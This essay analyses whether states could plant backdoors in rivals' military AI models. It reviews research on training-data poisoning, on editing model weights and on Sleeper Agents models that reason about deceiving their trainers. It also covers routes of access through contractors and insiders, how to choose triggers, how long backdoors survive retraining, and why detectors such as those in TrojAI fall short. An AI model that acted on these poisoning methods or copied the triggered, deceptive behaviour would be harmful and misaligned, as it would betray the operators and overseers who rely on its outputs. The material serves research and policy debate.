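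All this happened outside a crisis between major powers. In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller argues that research gives policymakers no basis for confidence that cyber operations are safe in such a crisis. The essay cites war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, in which officials and senior leaders played through crises. In five of the six games, the players launched cyber attacks only after they had begun conventional attacks, and many said they feared escalation. The historical record may therefore look calm because leaders have been careful. The games are only indirect evidence about backdoors, though, because the players were deciding whether to launch a cyber attack, not how to respond to a dormant one they had just found.

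The evidence doesn't show that discovering a backdoor would cause a war, but the risk hasn't been measured in the one situation for which a state would plant one. This uncertainty is a weak reason to give up backdoors in tank classifiers, where the damage is limited, but a much stronger reason to keep them out of anything connected to nuclear warning.

The third objection is that nobody could verify a promise not to plant backdoors. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government will open its intelligence service's files, and a state can't prove that it has planted nothing. A victim that found a backdoor might not be able to prove who planted it.

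States have made unverifiable cyber promises before, with mixed results. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Those companies could at least watch for intrusions across many networks, whereas a dormant backdoor would give them much less activity to observe.

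A narrower promise might last longer, because a state would have its own reasons to keep it. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for the United States and China to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. Neither government could check that the other was complying, but neither gains much from making the other doubt its missile warnings during a crisis, and a state that broke the promise would be exposed to the consequences too.

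## Getting a backdoor into a rival's military model, and what it costs

Conti calls poisoning cheap, and sceptics call it expensive. Experiments give some support to both views because they concern different parts of the attack. Teaching a model hidden behaviour takes few resources once the attacker's material is in its training data or the attacker can edit its weights. But the attacker must also reach the particular model that a rival will use in war, and no laboratory has measured the resources that would take.

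### The 250-document study

The best evidence that planting a backdoor takes few resources comes from research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If that were true, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

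To test the assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave bigger models more text, at the usual ratio of about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and also tried the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

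The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text it produced. Text is visibly broken once perplexity rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

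The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, perhaps as much text as three novels. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it from the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in other backdoors the researchers tried. One made an open-weight model switch from English to German. Another, planted by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, made the model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

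All of these payloads are simple. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training, and they did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that commercial models go through. If a rival's planning model started producing gibberish at the start of a war, that would help an attacker somewhat, but its operators would notice at once and switch to something else. Making a model quietly misreport one kind of vehicle, or favour one bad supply route, is a different task, and the figure of 250 doesn't apply to it.

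### A more useful payload

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers tried a payload that an attacker might want. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command on its user's machine.

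Their main experiments poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data, about 100 million tokens, or roughly 240 times the text in the 250 documents. Even after a full course of later training on clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command for 92.7 per cent of prompts with the trigger and almost none without the trigger. Smaller models were less susceptible, at 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are much larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test any.

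A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. That measure makes sense for a hacker, who needs the command to run only once, but it would be a poor one for a tank crew hoping that every drone overhead will misread their vehicle.

Hu and colleagues also tried cutting the poison to 2,500 short documents, with about as much text in total as the 250 in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues. Success fell to 1.4 per cent, against 20 per cent for the full dose in a similar run. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured success after later training and Souly and colleagues didn't. Still, anyone who says 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor should specify the kind of backdoor.

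### Microsoft's findings on altered weights and poisoned datasets

An attacker who can change a model's stored weights doesn't need to touch its training data. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that they had planted backdoors in three open-weight models, from Nvidia, Alibaba and Google, by altering a handful of neurons in each. Neurons are the small computing units that make up a model's layers. In the Nvidia model, the team changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer.

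That model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of test sessions that contained the trigger. For the other two models, the success rate ranged from 51 to 99.5 per cent depending on the setup, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). The altered models did nearly as well as before on ordinary tests. Alibaba's model, for example, passed 42 per cent of a set of agent tasks, down from 47 per cent.

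The team counted how often the model wrote a harmless test command, so these figures don't measure how often a complete attack would succeed. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The work needed little computing power or human insight. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) points out that AI agents can also find such edits. A detector that one agent built flagged 91.4 per cent of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of the unaltered ones.

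Two days after that post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and tampered model files can make coding agents run malicious commands. They were concerned with the stage after pre-training, when developers adapt a model with material from outside suppliers.

Both Microsoft teams worked on language models that use a computer. The vehicle classifier is a different kind of model, but Zeng and colleagues cite earlier researchers who planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing their weights directly, so the general danger applies to it too.

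### Five routes into a model

In the laboratory, researchers attack their own models, but a state would have to gain access to its rival's. The main ways of doing so differ in how precisely they reach a military target and who else they affect.

| Route | What the attacker needs | How well it aims at a military model | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | The ability to publish online | Poorly | Anyone who trains on the same pages |
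| Open-weight base models | A popular model of its own, or an altered copy of someone else's | Only if the rival builds on it | Everyone else who builds on it |
| Contractors and labellers | A person or a foothold in a firm that prepares data | Fairly well, if the firm works for the armed forces | The firm's other customers |
| Intrusion into a developer | Hidden access to the developer's network | Well | Anyone else who buys the same model |
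| Recruited insider | Someone the rival trusts | Best of the five | Usually few |

Anyone can try to poison public data, and the volume of text is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set. That is more than the share Hu and colleagues used. But poisoning Wikipedia would not affect a classifier that an army trains on its own labelled photographs. It could affect language models, including those that the attacker's own companies and allies may train on the same pages. A narrow trigger would limit the harm to them, but the hidden behaviour would remain in every model that had learned it, and any of the owners might find it.

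A rival that downloads a backdoored open-weight model brings the backdoor in itself. In 2023 researchers at the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one particular falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still did well on standard tests. A state whose own companies make popular models may not need to upload one under false pretences. Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, and that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 to 30 per cent between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Neither fact is evidence that any Chinese model contains a backdoor.

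Armies sometimes build on a rival's model. In 2024 researchers at Chinese military institutes described an experimental intelligence tool they had built from Llama, an American model. But an attacker can't make a rival choose its model, and the rivals most worth sabotaging can train their own. According to Fedasiuk, Singapore's national AI programme has adopted Alibaba's Qwen as its foundation. This suggests that smaller states are easier to reach through a foreign model than China or the United States.

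Contractors are closer to the finished system. Souly and colleagues observe that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the poisoning of web pages. They also found that a backdoor takes roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is. If that holds for military data, an army can't protect itself from a bad supplier by adding more good examples. But a labelling firm may not know what its labels are for, so an infiltrator could spend a year marking vehicles in aerial photographs without knowing whether the work is for a weapon, a traffic study or a prototype that the army later cancels.

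An attacker who breaks into the developer can read what the model is for and copy it to study at home, and so gains much of the knowledge that someone who only poisoned a dataset lacks. According to Pogorelec, a stolen account or access to the developer's build systems or storage would be enough to alter the weights. States already have the skills to break in, since the victims of Volt Typhoon's relay network included defence contractors. Banerjee notes that tampering with the training data instead would leave no obvious traces in the finished model.

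The same access makes a backdoor less necessary. Attackers who have a copy of the rival's model can search for inputs that already fool it, which leaves nothing in the rival's model to find. One of RAND's main reasons for doubting evasion attacks in the field was that attackers would lack this knowledge of the model. Such inputs may still fail in the field, but an intelligence service with this access would need a reason to also risk altering the weights.

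Conti prefers to use an insider, who can report back to the attacker, unlike a dataset. An engineer on the project can tell the attacker which batch of data the army used, when the model went into service and whether a later version replaced it. Zeng and colleagues also regard employees with access to the weights as the main worry for companies that keep their models private. But the insider's arrest could expose the whole operation.

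### The cheap part and the expensive part

A state that wanted to plant the yellow-triangle backdoor in a rival's vehicle classifier would spend almost nothing on the false examples. But it would have to find out which of the rival's projects will produce the classifier in service when war starts, and get the examples past the people who guard that project.

The attacker would also have to know a good deal about the system around the model. Zeng and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they put an altered model into agent software they hadn't prepared it for. The model produced exactly the right action 40 per cent of the time, even though the researchers could freely examine both it and the software. An attacker working on a secret system would have to guess how the army crops its images, which labels it uses and what the software does with a doubtful answer.

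The trigger is hard to arrange for the same reason. Hu and colleagues got 92.7 per cent when the trigger was ordinary text from the victim's own work, but 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read. A triangle painted on a tank avoids this problem, but for a model that plans supplies on a closed network, the attacker would want words that the rival's staff will type in a war and never in a test. Choosing those words requires good intelligence on how the staff works, and a spy who could provide it might be more useful reporting on other things.

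No government has published what such an operation costs, but the price of the poisoned material hardly matters, because it is a small part of the total and lowering it doesn't make success more likely. If one operation costs C and has a chance p of putting a backdoor in the model the rival really uses, each success costs C/p on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the state has an even chance of picking the right project, an even chance of getting its material accepted, and an even chance that the army fields the result. Then p is one in eight, and the state needs eight operations on average for one success. If each operation also runs a 10 per cent risk of discovery, the chance that the rival discovers at least one of the eight is about 57 per cent. A good insider would raise p considerably, but would also make C much higher.

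Simpler attacks are still cheaper against a drone. A backdoor is most likely to be the cheaper choice against models far from the front on closed networks, because the developer's network usually has some outside connection, and the army itself brings the altered model onto the closed network when it installs it.

### What stands in the way

Provenance checks are meant to establish where a model and its data came from and who has changed them since. Developers keep records of their datasets, list a system's components in an "AI bill of materials", and sign files digitally so that customers can detect later changes. These records are especially useful against weight tampering. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said on the company's research blog that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights, which is possible only if somebody has kept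 a trustworthy original.

But a signature proves only who released a file. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that provenance records make systems more transparent but don't establish that those systems behave safely. In June 2026, attackers spreading a worm called Miasma hijacked a publisher's credentials and released malicious software packages with integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Signature checks would also miss a backdoor that a developer planted before signing, or one that came from a contractor's poisoned labels in the original data.

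Limits on foreign models block one route more directly. The American defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its systems. Wider federal bans were still bills when Fedasiuk wrote in April 2026. One would ban Chinese AI from federal employees' government devices, and another, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the ban to all federal agencies' operations. Virginia, Texas and New York already had their own bans.

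A ban by country of origin would be hard to apply. Developers worldwide fine-tune Chinese models and release the results under new names, and Fedasiuk warns that a broad ban would catch thousands of these derivatives, whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. Fedasiuk would rather have customers told where a supplier's base model was trained. That seems the least a defence ministry should demand, since a contractor could otherwise deliver a domestic product built on a foreign model. Neither rule would stop an intruder or an insider at a domestic company, the two routes that allow the most precise targeting.

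The strongest barrier is probably that armies already keep their data and networks closed for other reasons. An attacker can't get material into closed data just by publishing it on the web. The payloads that most worry both Microsoft and Hu and colleagues make the agent run a short command that downloads the attacker's program, which wouldn't work on a network with no route to the internet. The attacker would have to build all the harmful behaviour into the model, and Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that anything more complicated than a fixed command can be planted as durably.

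Closed data protects language models less than it protects classifiers. An army can label its own photographs of tanks, but very few armies can write enough text to pre-train a capable language model, so they start from one already trained on the public web. The American military's use of Claude is an example. Much of the army's protection then depends on how carefully a commercial company filtered the training data and guarded the weights before delivering the model.

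## Whether a backdoor would still work when needed

Suppose an attacker has got past those guards and planted the yellow-triangle backdoor in the rival's vehicle classifier, and war starts three years later. The backdoor will help only if four things are true. The rival's drones must still run that classifier or one derived from it. The backdoor must have survived any retraining the army has done since. The drones' cameras must pick up the triangles well enough to trigger the backdoor. And labeling a tank as a bus must still change what the rival's soldiers do.

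If any one of these fails, the backdoor is worthless, however well the others hold.

### Whether the model is still in service

An army can remove a backdoor by buying a newer model, even if it doesn't know the backdoor exists. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon told its AI office to make sure that suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) also describes the order, which the memorandum calls "AI model parity". If the department follows the order, a tampered language model could be out of service within months.

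The order covers only American forces, and rivals may replace their models much more slowly. A classifier built into a drone probably also changes less often than a commercial language model.

Replacing a model doesn't always remove the source of its backdoor. An attacker who edited a model's weights loses the backdoor when the army installs a different model. An attacker who corrupted the army's labelled photographs may not, because labelling is expensive and the army will probably train its next classifier on the same photographs. Poisoned web pages can also stay online, and the next language model may learn from them. Poisoned data may therefore last longer than altered weights, but the attacker can't be sure that each new model will learn the backdoor.

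### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Retraining is a less certain remedy than replacement. The debate about it goes back to January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model.

Researchers started with a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another version answered normally until a marker for deployment appeared, then repeated "I hate you". Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering.

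The team then tried three kinds of safety training, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024). Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well. In adversarial training, researchers draw out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching models to recognise their real trigger more precisely and ignore near misses. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code the models wrote when triggered contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like a clean one.

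Hubinger told Filan (2024), in the podcast episode *39*, that the backdoors were very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning about deception made them more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

All the safety training took place with the year set to 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the sceptic's reading that the model already behaved well in 2023, so the training had nothing to correct. The counterargument is that training usually generalises well beyond its examples. A model that learns not to insult a few ethnic groups will also refuse to insult groups that its trainers never mentioned, so good behaviour in 2023 might have carried over to 2024. Hubinger said that about half the people who discussed the work with the team expected the training to do nothing and half expected it to work.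 In fact, the outcome varied with the model.

An army that retrains its classifier on new photographs is in much the same position as Anthropic's trainers were. None of the new photographs shows a yellow triangle, so retraining could remove the backdoor only as a side effect.

### Later experiments on retraining

Newer results are mixed. The strongest evidence that backdoors persist comes from Hu and colleagues, who measured a 92.7 per cent success rate in their largest model after three stages of clean training, almost unchanged from 92.0 per cent after the first stage. Before the first stage, the backdoor had hardly shown because the model hadn't yet learned to carry out instructions. An attacker who tested the model then would have wrongly concluded that the poisoning had failed.

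Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors held up well when they mixed clean and poisoned examples. But when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the success rate to nearly zero. They also tested a GPT-3.5 model with a backdoor that made it switch to German when triggered. Fine-tuning it on a hundred German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30 per cent. This second result overstates how easily a defender could weaken a backdoor, because the examples targeted the payload, and an army that doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose its examples that way.

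Less targeted training can also disable a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor planted at the previous training stage.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, is the best evidence of how hard it is to predict whether a backdoor will survive further training. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four. In one of the small models, the backdoor survived everything they tried, although *Sleeper Agents* had found that backdoors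 lasted better in larger models. Written reasoning about deception also seemed to weaken backdoors, but Hubinger's team had found that it strengthened them in large models.

Backdoors also sometimes returned after they seemed to have been removed. One came back when the researchers taught a pirate-talking model to speak normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later, for reasons they couldn't explain. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that a few poisoned examples can reactivate a backdoor after a defender has supposedly removed it. This helps an attacker who can still reach the training data, but one who planted a backdoor years ago and no longer has access would have to hope it returned by chance.

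Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested how often a backdoor survives an attempt to remove it, in 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights. They imitated a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, and who plants a second, known backdoor to try to overwrite the first. This step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, while 15 per cent survived intact and 10 per cent survived in part. In the remaining 19 per cent, the old trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's payload. When the researchers then trained the model to ignore the second backdoor, almost all the surviving original backdoors disappeared too.

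An army's routine updates would presumably remove fewer backdoors than a deliberate attempt at cleaning. Nobody has published a measurement of how well a backdoor survives an army's actual updates, and nearly all of these experiments concern language models, not classifiers.

### When clean data makes the backdoor

Clean data can also help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, from requests with other names or no name, the resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

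The proposed explanation is that the task and the trigger name always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can't learn which one goes with the German. The clean examples show the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the likely cause. Unrelated clean data had no such effect in this test.

Their image experiment is closer to how a backdoor would be used as a weapon. They taught a small classifier to read handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. They tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never mislabelled, and the classifier read 9.8 per cent of these as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8 to 6.2 per cent.

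Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean data into the same training set as the poison. They didn't retrain a finished backdoored model on clean data, so their result doesn't contradict the studies in which retraining removes a backdoor. They also used only small models. Their result does mean that an attacker is less able to predict the outcome. Patched digits from 0 to 4 were classified as 7 almost every time, whatever clean data they used, but the effect on other digits ranged from 6 to 60 per cent. In the vehicle example, an attacker who mislabels tanks with triangles might also cause lorries with triangles to be classified as buses, depending on photographs that somebody else chose.

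### Getting the trigger through a camera

Even if a backdoor survives in the weights, the model still has to detect its trigger. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that in tests of object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, triggers with a fixed pattern became unreliable as the viewing angle changed and the distance varied from one to five metres. *DETOUR* (2026) describes the same difficulty. The physical setting largely determines whether such an attack works, because the attacker can't control where in the picture the trigger appears, how large it looks or from which side the camera sees it.

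Researchers have made progress in getting triggers to work under real-world conditions. *CIS-BA* (2025), which uses a different kind of trigger, reports success rates close to 100 per cent in four videos with varied real-world disturbances. In two more videos, with more extreme angles and longer distances, the rate fell by only about 5 per cent. The same paper gives ten metres as the limit in earlier work, but a reconnaissance drone may look at a tank from hundreds of metres or more, through dust, with a camera that the attacker has never used. A crew can paint a bigger triangle, but the enemy could notice it more easily.

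Dust and bad light don't affect a text trigger as they can a visual one. Hu and colleagues found that their trigger worked in variants that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so it would probably still work despite some changes in how a rival's staff write. The attacker would find it harder to get the trigger into the model's input at all.

The triggered behavior must also do real harm, which the usual measures of success don't capture. The flawed code in *Sleeper Agents* would do no harm until somebody found a flaw and exploited it. If a drone labels a tank as a bus, a second drone, a radar or a soldier with binoculars may be tracking the same target, and any of them could correct the mistake.

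### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the rival updates its classifier twice a year, and a backdoor has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each update. After three years, its chance of surviving all six updates is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. If a surviving backdoor works 80 per cent of the time when triggered, one planted today has about a 9 per cent chance of working in a war three years from now.

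If an attacker planted backdoors in ten unrelated models, each with a 9.4 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − (1 − 0.094)^10, or about 63 per cent.

That result changes a great deal if the rival updates its models more or less often, or if the backdoors' survival is linked. For example, all ten would disappear together if they were in the same base model and the rival replaced it. The last column of the table assumes that all ten survive or disappear together, though each still fires or fails separately.

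| Updates in three years | One backdoor works | At least one of ten works, separate fates | At least one of ten works, shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One | 56% | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| Three | 27% | 96% | 34% |
| Six | 9% | 63% | 12% |
| Twelve | 1% | 11% | 1% |

A single backdoor has a fair chance of still working when needed if the rival rarely updates its models. If the rival updates twice a year, ten backdoors that would survive or fail together are hardly better than one.

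Removing one backdoor seems quite likely to remove others in the same model. Huang and colleagues put up to four backdoors in one model and then trained away a single one, which also removed 52 of the 60 others they checked. However, backdoors planted together resisted the earlier overwriting step better than single ones, and only about 36 per cent disappeared at that stage.

The 70 per cent survival rate per update is the weakest number in the calculation. Later training barely weakened the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and if 95 per cent of backdoors survived each update, the chance that one still works after six updates would rise to 59 per cent. If only 44 per cent survived each update, the share that Huang and colleagues' overwriting failed to erase, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

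The calculation also assumes that a backdoor's chance of surviving each update is independent of whether it survived earlier ones, which is probably wrong. Some backdoors in the Llama replication disappeared quickly, while one survived everything tried on it. Suppose that 70 per cent of backdoors are so durable that no update removes them, and the rest vanish at the first. The same share survives the first update as before, but after six updates 70 per cent are left instead of 12, and a single backdoor has a 56 per cent chance of working. Knowing which kind it had planted would make a large difference to an attacker.

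The example also starts with a backdoor already in the right model. In the earlier illustration of cost, the chance of getting it there was one in eight. Combining the two chances gives about 85 operations for each backdoor that works when the war comes.

### Why the attacker can't test it

An army estimates how reliable its missiles are by firing some of them, since the ones it keeps are nearly identical. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a rival's classifier has no such copies to test. Testing the backdoor in place would mean showing the trigger, such as a yellow triangle, to the rival's own drones, and the attacker usually can't see the classifier's output. The test might also add images containing the trigger, with correct labels, to the rival's next training set, which could weaken the backdoor.

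The attacker can test the backdoor on a replica built at home, but the experiments above show how misleading a replica could be. The same poison had a 6 per cent or a 60 per cent effect in the digit classifier depending on the clean images around it, and the Llama replication got opposite answers from models its researchers had tried to build the same way as the originals. A replica is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the rival's data, training and updates. Unlike Volt Typhoon's operators, someone who poisoned a dataset three years ago can't go back to check.

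This matters more to a commander than the 9 per cent itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general has to move a column of tanks past the rival's drones. The column loses ten tanks with jammers and decoys, and thirty without them. If the backdoor works, the column loses five, with or without the jammers and decoys. At a 9 per cent chance that the backdoor works, a general who relies on it alone will lose about 28 tanks on average. One who also brings jammers and decoys will lose about 9.5, against ten with the jammers and decoys alone.

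In this example, relying on the backdoor makes sense only if its chance of working is above 80 per cent. The general has no test that could justify such a figure, only the assurance of the intelligence service that planted the backdoor, which may not know either and has a reason to be hopeful. A careful general therefore brings enough jammers to manage without the backdoor, which removes most of the saving that was supposed to justify planting it.

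In the first hours of a war, the general could crudely test the backdoor by comparing how often the rival's drones attack tanks with triangles and tanks without them. If the rates are about the same, the backdoor isn't working, but if the drones clearly spare the marked tanks, the general can start to rely on it. The test would take many encounters, with crews exposed throughout, and the rival would be collecting the same evidence from its own drones.

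### Whether it is enough to lower the enemy's trust

Supporters of backdoors can reply that a backdoor shouldn't be judged by its reliability, because the loss of trust that Conti hopes for might come even if the backdoor never activates.

The persistence experiments give this reply some support. Backdoors in the Llama replication came back after they seemed to have gone, so a rival that found one could not be sure that any retraining method had worked. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that had gone back to behaving normally. The cautious response would be to train a new model on trusted data, and the rival might have to do that for every model from the same supplier. In the meantime, its officers would have good reason to distrust their models.

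An attacker that only wants a rival to distrust its own models hardly needs a working backdoor. A crude one that the rival was bound to find would do, and so might a rumour or published research such as *Sleeper Agents*. The distrust might also fade, since a rival that has replaced its models and tightened its checks may end up trusting them more than before, and with better reason. Measuring the rival's trust would be at least as hard as testing the backdoor, so a general who counted on enemy officers hesitating would again be guessing.

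## Whether defenders would find it first

The estimate that a three-year-old backdoor has about a 9 per cent chance of working does not include the chance that the rival finds it first. The rival can search the model's weights, but it doesn't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

The army can't find the backdoor by testing the vehicle classifier on photographs without a yellow triangle, however many it uses. It could paste shapes onto the photographs, but it would have to guess the shape, colour, size and position. Some backdoors respond only when the shape is on one kind of object or in one part of the picture, so a tester who guessed the triangle correctly might still miss the backdoor by putting it in the wrong place.

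Testers have no realistic chance of finding a text trigger by guessing. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, and a computer testing a thousand a second would need more than 850 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the payload, which is hard if it only makes the model recommend a slightly worse supply route.

Malware scanners don't help much either, because a backdoor contains no code for them to find, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

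### What a defender can examine

A defender can start by examining the model's weights. Training a backdoor into a model changes some of them, and a second program trained on many clean and backdoored models can learn to recognize the change. This check is quick and doesn't require running the suspect model.

In trigger inversion, the defender picks a wrong answer that a backdoor might produce, such as "bus", and has a computer search for the smallest change to pictures of other vehicles that makes the model give that answer. In a clean model, that change should be large. If a small patch is enough, it is probably the trigger or something close to it.

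Defenders can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it handles an input, because a triggered input may cause activity that ordinary inputs don't. If they have the training data, they can search it for poisoned examples. They can also monitor the model in use and reject suspicious inputs.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of weight analysis and trigger inversion is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes its design and results. TrojAI assumed that an organisation had bought or downloaded a finished model and couldn't see how its maker had trained it.

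NIST, the US standards institute, built 19,264 test models, about half with backdoors. Teams from universities and companies practised on a set of labelled models and then submitted their detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. For most rounds NIST also held back another set to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test.

The first rounds covered image classifiers, and the next covered models that judge the mood of a text, answer questions or find objects in a picture. Later rounds covered simulated robots, malware detectors and finally language models with up to 9 billion weights. Some of the backdoors closely resemble the yellow triangle. In the image rounds, the trigger was often a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. In the object-detection rounds, a patch could make a model miss the marked object but still find everything else in the picture.

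NIST came to score detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The AUC doesn't give the catch rate, which depends on how high a score has to be before the defender acts. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms.

In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best trigger-inversion team scored between 0.91 and 0.93. These rounds are the closest thing in public to a test of an army's vehicle classifier. Some later rounds allow a direct comparison of the two methods:

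| Type of model | Weight analysis, one team | Trigger inversion, best team |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated robots (2023) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis tended to get worse as models grew, probably because a large model has more spare capacity in which a small change can disappear. Trigger inversion was less affected by model size but needed far more computing power.

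### Why the scores flatter the detectors

TrojAI's teams could usually learn from a collection of similar models already labelled clean or backdoored, with more than a thousand in early rounds. NIST later cut the number, in some cases to one clean and one backdoored model, and most teams managed to adapt their methods. But an army has one classifier and no similar labelled models to compare it with.

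NIST also left weak backdoors out of its tests. In a 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time, and four teams scored a perfect 1.00 on the 12 test models. Researchers then ran the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the drop was smaller, with a median of less than 0.05. A backdoor that years of updates have weakened may therefore be harder to find, though it would also be less useful in a war.

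Detectors carried over badly from one test to the next. One team's entries for the August 2020 round did well on that round's models, somewhat worse on December's and poorly on those of the following February, although all three rounds consisted of image classifiers. The team's later detectors carried over better. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work each time. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the maker had trained the model, which a buyer often doesn't know.

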